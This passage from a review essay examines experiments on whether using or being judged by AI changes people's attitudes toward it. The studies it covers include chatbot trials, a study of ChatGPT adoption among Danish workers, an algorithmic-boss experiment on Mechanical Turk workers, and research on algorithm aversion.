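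People given the chat assistant or the ready-made replies became more likely to say that AI suggestions would encourage them to join online discussions, compared with the group that had no AI. The questionnaire also covered misinformation, toxicity, polarisation and regulation, but Møller and colleagues include only the change in willingness to take part in their main results. That question is closely tied to the tool people had just tried, so a more favourable answer to it is much narrower than a better opinion of AI in general.

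Participants using the chat and conversation-starter versions rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality than people on the site without AI did. Comments drew more "dislike" reactions with all four tools. Participants with AI tools suspected that 38 to 44 per cent of the others were using AI, compared with 14 per cent on the site without it. Many described AI-written comments as generic or robotic.

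The same half-hour made some people more eager to use AI themselves but less happy with what it did to the conversation. Palm and colleagues' survey showed a similar split between support and worry. The person using the tool gets the convenience, but everyone in the discussion has to read the result. An experiment that gives one person a chatbot in isolation can't measure the effect on the rest of the group, so it will tend to make experience with AI look better for attitudes than it is.

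The five people in each discussion influence each other, so 680 participants provide less information than 680 people questioned separately. One dull or quarrelsome group can shift an average.

### Five days with a chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, a longer study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. The team works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells chatbots.

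Participants rated the chatbot as increasingly competent, useful and close to them. Each rating rose by about 0.14 or 0.15 points per session, or roughly 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. After the study, they also agreed more strongly that it is acceptable for other people to turn to chatbots for advice (up 0.17 points), care (0.45) and friendship (0.47), and to tell them intimate things (0.74).

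Akbulut and colleagues gave everyone in their study a chatbot and randomised only what information it had about the person. It either remembered earlier conversations, received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or had no information about them. Ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness rose at about the same rate in all three conditions, and the researchers conclude that repeated exposure drives the change more than personalisation does. That is a fair reading of the comparison between conditions, but the rise itself is a before-and-after result with no comparison group, like the one from the Copilot trial in North Carolina.

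Over the five days, the topic changed along with participants' familiarity with the chatbot, and they answered the same questions repeatedly. Habit alone probably does not explain the trend, because ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's responses were stayed flat. Those ratings should also have risen if participants had simply become more generous with each questionnaire. Dropout matters more, because the researchers analysed only the 999 people who finished all five sessions, out of 1,107 who finished the first. The results therefore describe people who were willing to return to a chatbot every day for five days.

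The study cannot separate mere exposure from learning, since both predict rising ratings for a chatbot that gives good advice. Adding a group that used a deliberately mediocre chatbot for five days would help distinguish the two.

Surprisingly, people randomly assigned a chatbot that knew something about them ended up less willing to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them (by 0.22 points with memory and 0.15 with the questionnaire). The differences are small, and the researchers had not planned to test them, but they suggest that personalizing a chatbot does not always improve people's opinion of the technology.

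### What students thought AI did for them

Contractor and Reyes studied people who started with high expectations. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Only some of them could use AI. A week later everyone took a test without AI, and those who had been allowed to use it earlier scored 3.9 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 8 points.

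The researchers then asked the students how they would have scored in the opposite condition, and how they thought other people had done.

| Believed effect of AI access on test scores (points) | Students denied AI | Students allowed AI |
|---|---|---|
| On their own score | +25.5 | +3.0 |
| On other students' scores | +14.2 | +11.2 |

Students who were not allowed to use AI thought it would have helped them more than six times as much as it actually helped those who were allowed to use it. The second group gave an estimate close to the actual effect. About 30 per cent of that group did not use AI, and presumably said it made no difference. Even if all of them answered zero, the average estimate among the students who did use it would be only about 4 points.

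Students may have learned from using AI that it helps less than they had thought, a result that advocates of AI training may not expect. But more than 80 per cent of students at the college already used AI, and it would be strange if one session corrected a large misjudgment that months of coursework with ChatGPT had not. Another explanation is that people who have done a piece of work give themselves the credit. This fits well with the finding that students allowed to use AI thought it had helped others almost four times as much as it had helped them. That finding would also fit Mutz's idea that people keep their own experience separate from their view of the wider world.

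People do not always correct their expectations in this way. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers predicted that AI tools would speed them up by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had actually made them 19 per cent slower. Developers can learn from a crash that their code is wrong, but not how long the job would have taken without AI.

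Students allowed to use AI also enjoyed the task slightly more, rating their enjoyment 0.58 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They did better on the tests but did not feel more skilled or rate their knowledge of the topic higher. Enjoyment may partly explain why the British participants called AI beneficial a few minutes after it had helped them with three tedious tasks.

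### Does a better opinion of AI lead to use?

All these experiments change use and measure opinions, whereas a direct test of self-selection has to change opinions and measure use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) did this in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey Danish workers in 11 occupations that ChatGPT could affect, including teachers, journalists, accountants and software developers.

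Each worker looked at six typical tasks from their occupation and said whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needs. A random half of the 12,093 workers in this part of the study then saw their own answers next to an expert assessment, with a short explanation. The rest saw only their own answers. The expert assessment came partly from a GPT model, which rated the tasks before Humlum and Vestergaard rated them independently and checked the results with industry specialists.

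The information closed about 15 per cent of the gap between what workers believed and what the experts said. When the researchers questioned 4,051 of the workers again two weeks later, more than half of that shift remained. Plans to use ChatGPT moved a little in the expected direction, but for the sample as a whole the change could be due to chance. The change in plans was clearer among women, whose beliefs also moved more than twice as far as men's. Use of ChatGPT over the two weeks did not change for either sex.

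Humlum and Vestergaard blame obstacles at work for keeping people from using ChatGPT. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, the published version of their study, reports that among people who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task takes but did not plan to use it, 42 per cent said they needed training and 36 per cent said their employer restricted it. Fewer than 9 per cent mentioned a fear of becoming dependent on it or losing their job. Asking for training may sometimes have been a polite way of declining, because ChatGPT needs no technical skill and people who had tried it were less likely to say they needed training.

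The experiment is too imprecise to rule out that attitudes drive use. It moved beliefs only slightly, so even a strong effect of beliefs on use would have produced a tiny change in use. Humlum and Vestergaard also estimate how a worker's chance of using ChatGPT would change if they went from thinking it could halve the time on none of their tasks to thinking it could do so on all of them. Their estimates are consistent with anything from a 53-point fall to a 40-point rise. Among workers who did not see the expert ratings, the link between belief and use implies a difference of about 26 points for the same change in belief, which is well inside that range.

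The descriptive part of the study is more informative. Workers who had used ChatGPT thought it could halve the time on 32.6 per cent of their tasks, compared with 30.6 per cent for workers who had never used it. The two figures should be much further apart if belief in ChatGPT's usefulness decided who took it up, or if using it greatly raised that belief. The correlation between workers' estimates of time saved and their earlier use was 0.19, compared with the 0.63 that Davis found between perceived usefulness and use in the 1980s. Workers who had never used ChatGPT planned to use it in only 3.3 per cent of the tasks where they thought it would halve their time.

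This suggests that people who use AI at work are not mainly those who think it saves the most time. They may still differ from non-users in curiosity or enjoyment, which the experiment did not try to change. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, although both were about equally optimistic about the time it saves. Since women also view AI less favourably in most polls, a comparison of users and non-users in an office is partly a comparison of men and women. Employers' restrictions keep some willing people from using AI at work, so opinions should affect who uses it there less than who uses it at home.

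### Why workplace trials say little about attitudes

Companies could answer much of this question by handing out AI licences by lottery. Researchers have run many randomised trials of AI with workers such as consultants, software developers and customer-service staff, but they usually measure output. Haslberger and colleagues made the same complaint in 2024, saying that economists study productivity and political scientists study decisions made about citizens. Contractor and Reyes mention an exception, Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment with writing tasks, in which ChatGPT raised professionals' enjoyment of the task by almost half a standard deviation. But people can enjoy a task more with AI without approving of AI, and those professionals were doing set exercises, not their own jobs.

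A good trial would also have to be large. Suppose a company gives licences to half its staff by lottery, 60 per cent of the winners use AI, and 20 per cent of the losers use some other AI tool anyway. The lottery then determines AI use for only 40 per cent of staff. If using AI makes 10 in 100 people more favourable to it, the two halves will differ by only 4 percentage points. The company would need about 2,500 people in each half for a good chance of detecting that difference with one questionnaire, and fewer if it also surveyed everyone before the lottery.

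## Experiments in which AI decides about people

A company that hands out AI licences by lottery learns how people react to a tool, but not how warehouse workers react when a program sets their shifts or how applicants react when a program rejects them. These people did not choose the system, cannot ignore or correct its output, and may lose money or a job because of it.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, point out that people who deal with government can choose whether to apply, but usually not whether an official or an automated system handles their case. Arkansas used a system that cut disabled people's caregiver hours without good reason. Michigan used another to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of residents of fraud, and seized millions of dollars from them. Researchers could not ethically impose such losses at random, so experiments on being judged by AI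 use much smaller ones.

### An algorithm as the boss

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University ran the most direct test. They published it in the *British Journal of Political Science* as *The Politics of Using AI in Policy Implementation*, and King's College London summarised it in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (April 2026). They ran the experiment in February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot. Only 15 per cent of the participants were familiar with ChatGPT.

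Margalit and Raviv invited 2,375 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay. The first survey, which paid 80 cents, asked how far people supported using predictive algorithms instead of humans for various public decisions. It then offered them further work, either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating the tone of comments for $3. The advertisement described the better-paid job as suitable for competent people who see "the bigger picture".

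Three days later, workers who followed a link learned which job they had got. Some read that an algorithm had assessed them, and others that a member of the human resources team, called Daniel or Danielle, had. Some got the job they wanted, while others read that they were less suitable and would receive only $1. Chance decided both the outcome and the assessor named. Everyone then did the same work under different labels, so the task could not explain any difference in performance.

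The third part of the experiment was built into the work itself. Each worker read eight expert comments and rated each one on a scale from very negative to very positive. Some workers read mostly optimistic comments about AI, for example about its accuracy, others read mostly pessimistic ones, for example about racial bias, and the rest read comments about the future of fashion. One of the eight comments always went against the tone of the others, so the researchers could check whether people were reading.

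Four to seven days after the task, the workers received an invitation to a seemingly unrelated survey from what looked like a different employer. (King's College London's summary incorrectly says "weeks later".) The survey again asked about algorithms in public decisions, including parole, police patrols, food stamps, visa applications and the siting of homeless shelters, and 1,502 people completed it. The disguise made workers less likely to answer to please the researchers.

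### Support for AI in government barely moved

Most workers initially opposed the use of algorithms in public decisions, particularly decisions that punish individuals, and having an algorithmic boss did not change this. Margalit and Raviv combined the answers into an index. Workers with an algorithmic boss scored between 0.001 and 0.010 higher than workers with a human boss, depending on the statistical model, but none of these differences was significant.

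The researchers call the index standardised, but their margins of error are far too small for a scale measured in standard deviations, so it probably runs from about 0 to 1. An effect of 0.010 would then be a hundredth of the full range, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.015 either way. The experiment therefore found no clear effect, and its results make a sizeable average effect of this particular encounter unlikely.

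A refusal by the algorithm did not lower support either, compared with a refusal by a person, and answers given straight after the task showed no change. This evidence is less precise, because testing whether the algorithm mattered more to refused workers means comparing differences between four groups, which roughly doubles the margin of error. The test could easily have missed an extra effect of 0.02 among those workers.

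Margalit and Raviv checked whether the workers had noticed who assessed them, and most had. Over 73 per cent of those assigned a task by the algorithm later said that the employer's algorithm had given it to them, compared with 10 per cent of those assigned by a person. Of the latter, 79 per cent correctly named the team member. Some workers also complained. One wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally", and another that "Daniel is clueless about me".

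The researchers also used the random assignment, much as Contractor and Reyes did, to estimate the effect on the workers who noticed the message. This estimate was larger, as it must be when some people miss the message, but still far from statistically significant.

Their stronger argument is based on behaviour. Workers with the algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. They also classified the comments less accurately, but this result is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than usual. *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), the registered plan for a companion study in the same setting, made classification errors the main measure of performance. The evidence for worse performance is therefore weaker than the evidence for lower satisfaction.

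Margalit and Raviv conclude that the treatment was strong enough to affect behaviour but not political views. This reasonably answers the objection that participants did not notice the treatment, but it does not show that the treatment was strong enough to test the effect of losing a job or a benefit. Someone can be annoyed enough to rush an eight-minute task without being annoyed enough to reconsider who should decide on parole.

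### One encounter, two dollars, online workers

The encounter was brief and the loss was $2. The workers minded the loss, which was large relative to a $1 task, but it didn't threaten anyone's livelihood. Under the theory that bad experiences count for more, we would expect a reaction mainly from people with worse experiences, such as being rejected by software for twenty jobs in a row.

Experiments on online workers are harder to interpret. These workers get their jobs through a platform, so even those assigned by "Danielle" were probably used to automated systems at work, just as the comparison group in the British experiment already had ChatGPT accounts. One more algorithm may add little to the workers' exposure. Margalit and Raviv reduced this problem by excluding the most active workers, who do about a fifth of the tasks on the site, and the remaining workers' initial views resembled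 those in national surveys.

The algorithm was also only a label. Workers reacted to being told that software had evaluated them, and they had no chance to find out how well it did so. Staff who deal with a real screening system for months hear about colleagues it evaluated wrongly, though they might also find it fairer than the manager it replaced. The experiment usefully isolates the effect of knowing that an algorithm decided, but it leaves out most of what a person could learn from working under one.

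Another objection is that workers experienced an algorithm that allocated jobs, but then answered questions about policing and visas, and none about hiring. Margalit and Raviv raise this objection, and suggest that a bad experience with software that assesses job applicants might change views on government hiring and little else. They propose studying people whom a government system has approved or refused for a visa, permit or benefit. Such a study could find that experience matters a great deal within its own domain. Their result is strong evidence only against the broader claim that contact with AI decisions makes people comfortable with AI decisions in general.

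### Information had more effect than experience

Reading comments about AI did change opinions. Days later, workers who had classified optimistic comments about AI scored 0.043 to 0.045 higher on the index than those who had read about fashion. The shift on single questions could be substantial. For example, optimistic comments raised by 12 percentage points the support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and pessimistic comments lowered it by 8.

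Cheerful comments about fashion had no effect, so optimism alone was not responsible. The comments about AI did not affect opinions on unrelated policies such as background checks for gun buyers. Workers in the optimistic group most often named the comments about accuracy and workplace safety as the most convincing. Few were impressed by the argument that human judges get tired or moody.

The comments had little influence on views about parole or restraining orders, where support for AI was already lowest. So a government could perhaps use a page of good arguments to persuade people to accept software that directs building inspectors, but not software that decides who leaves prison.

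Optimistic comments raised support both among workers who started out sceptical and among the rest. Pessimistic comments lowered support among those who started out favourable but hardly affected the sceptics, whose support had less room to fall. In the nanotechnology experiment, however, the same information seemed to push people with different values apart. But that information was balanced, while Margalit and Raviv's was mostly one-sided, and people given seven arguments for one side have less room to pick the ones they already agree with. Margalit and Raviv also grouped people by their earlier opinion of AI, not by their values.

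Democrats and Republicans in the 2023 sample did not differ significantly in their views on AI in government, but the researchers warn that people's openness to new information may not last. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, still describe AI as an issue that has not become strongly polarising. In Pew's polls, however, concern has since moved in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats, so an American repeat of the experiment might now find more resistance.

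These results do not compare information and experience fairly. The comments dealt with the accuracy and bias of AI decisions, which is close to what the final survey asked about, while working under the algorithmic boss gave workers no information about either. A fairer test would let some people see how accurate an algorithm is by watching it work. Psychologists have done this many times, with results unfavorable to the algorithm.

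### People who watch an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the largest, 1,036 online participants predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as each state's population and number of major airports. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the paid round, some participants saw ten of the model's forecasts with the right answers, some saw ten of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

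The model was much better. It was wrong by about 4.4 places on average in the practice round, and people by 8.3. Everyone would have done better, on average, to choose it. *Reproducing the original findings*, an independent reanalysis of the data, gives the exact counts:

| What people saw first | People | Chose the model | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 267 | 145 | 54 |
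| Their own forecasts | 261 | 157 | 60 |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 111 | 44 |
| Both | 255 | 106 | 42 |

Seeing the model at work cut the share who chose it from 57 per cent (first two rows combined) to 43 per cent (last two rows combined). People who saw their own mistakes did not abandon their own judgement in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion", and attribute it partly to people losing confidence faster in a machine than in a human after seeing either make a mistake.

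Experience made people's beliefs about the model more accurate, as the learning theory predicts. Participants with no experience expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it forecast expected 15. It actually got six. But people responded to their lower estimates by choosing a worse forecaster. They had also halved their estimate of their own perfect forecasts, from 17 to 8 (the truth was about 2), yet this did not turn them away from their own forecasts.

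In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, including in one study where the alternative was another person's forecasts. But almost half of the people with no experience of the model also rejected it, and more than four in ten of those who had seen its errors still chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the largest study partly because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

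They also noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. This comparison is only suggestive because it draws on separate experiments, but it fits the idea that people resist automation most in tasks they would otherwise do themselves. The same team's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Doctors and loan officers can often make such changes, but patients and borrowers usually can't.

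### Later findings on aversion

Researchers have since found aversion in some settings and not in others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did tasks with an algorithm's advice. On the easier rounds, where they could check the right answer by eye, both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This rate is high, but it counts every failure to follow good advice as aversion, whatever the reason.

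Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, told people that answers to economics questions came from human economists or from AI chatbots, then asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. Participants did not favour the answers attributed to the economists. Antoniou's review of earlier work also lists studies in which people preferred algorithms, and an investment experiment in which they cared mainly about returns.

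Pooled results suggest a small average aversion to AI that depends heavily on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation more negative than the comparison. They argue that this resistance is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. According to MIT Sloan (2025), another meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, examined more than 160 studies to explain the variation and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment.

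Decisions about people usually fail the second condition because an applicant wants someone to consider her circumstances. The worker who complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally" raised this objection. Someone who has come to trust a chatbot with spreadsheets has learned about its capability, but that doesn't answer the objection. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also distinguishes AI as a tool from AI as an agent that makes decisions. In its pooled data from over 119,000 people, the role AI plays was one of the influences on acceptance.

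### Judging a tool and judging a policy

A few minutes' experience changed people's minds in Dietvorst and colleagues' study but not in Margalit and Raviv's, but the two teams measured different things. The forecasters in the first study chose between one model and one human for a task they had just seen the model do. The online workers in the second gave their opinion on whether governments should use algorithms for decisions they had never seen an algorithm make. The second study's closest measure to the forecasters' choice was how workers felt about their own assignment, and they felt less positive when an algorithm had made it than when a human had.

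The forecasters also saw the right answer after each prediction, while the rejected workers saw only the decision and could not confirm a suspected mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to accept algorithms whose errors they never see, and gave patients in doctors' offices as an example. If they are right, people whom AI judges may stay neutral about it because they lack evidence of its errors, and a scandal that exposes those errors could quickly change their attitudes.

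Mutz's point that people keep their own experiences separate from politics explains the rest of the contrast about as well as any other account. It would also help reconcile the null result with the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, in which using a helpful tool improved people's opinions of AI in general. Margalit and Raviv suggest two other explanations. People may struggle to connect what happens to them with the policy question, or they may make the connection but judge the policy by its effects on society.

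Experiments on AI management, like workplace trials of AI tools, rarely help to choose between these explanations because they tend to measure how people work. For example, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) tested how automated control decisions affect workers' performance and reciprocity towards employers.

### When one failure counts against all algorithms

People sometimes carry a judgement from one algorithm to another. In 13 registered studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues had people read about a mistake in a public service and then estimate how likely a different agency was to make a similar one. In one study, participants read that Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half were told that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had.

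Those who read about the algorithm thought an algorithm in Kentucky was more likely to get such calculations wrong (5.32 on a seven-point scale) than the others thought a person there was (4.84). The gap was about as large in a sample matched to the US population and among people with technical jobs or training. The gap did not vary with people's scores on a test of knowledge about AI.

These figures alone don't prove that the story caused the gap, since people might already have expected more mistakes from algorithms. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in another study by telling everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77.

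The researchers attribute the extra generalisation to people seeing algorithms as much the same. It disappeared when a description stressed that the algorithms differed from one another. Agencies buy or build their systems separately, so the belief is often false, but people applying for a benefit cannot be expected to know that.

This is compatible with the result from the algorithmic boss. Longoni's participants read about failures rather than experiencing them, so their reaction is another effect of information. They also generalised between nearly identical tasks, such as benefit calculations in two different states, rather than between tasks as different as job allocation and parole. The failure was also explicit in the news story but not in the message to the rejected workers. A man turned down by one company's screening program might therefore expect the next company's program to treat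 him badly, particularly if he reads that the first one was faulty, without changing his opinion of algorithms in the courts.
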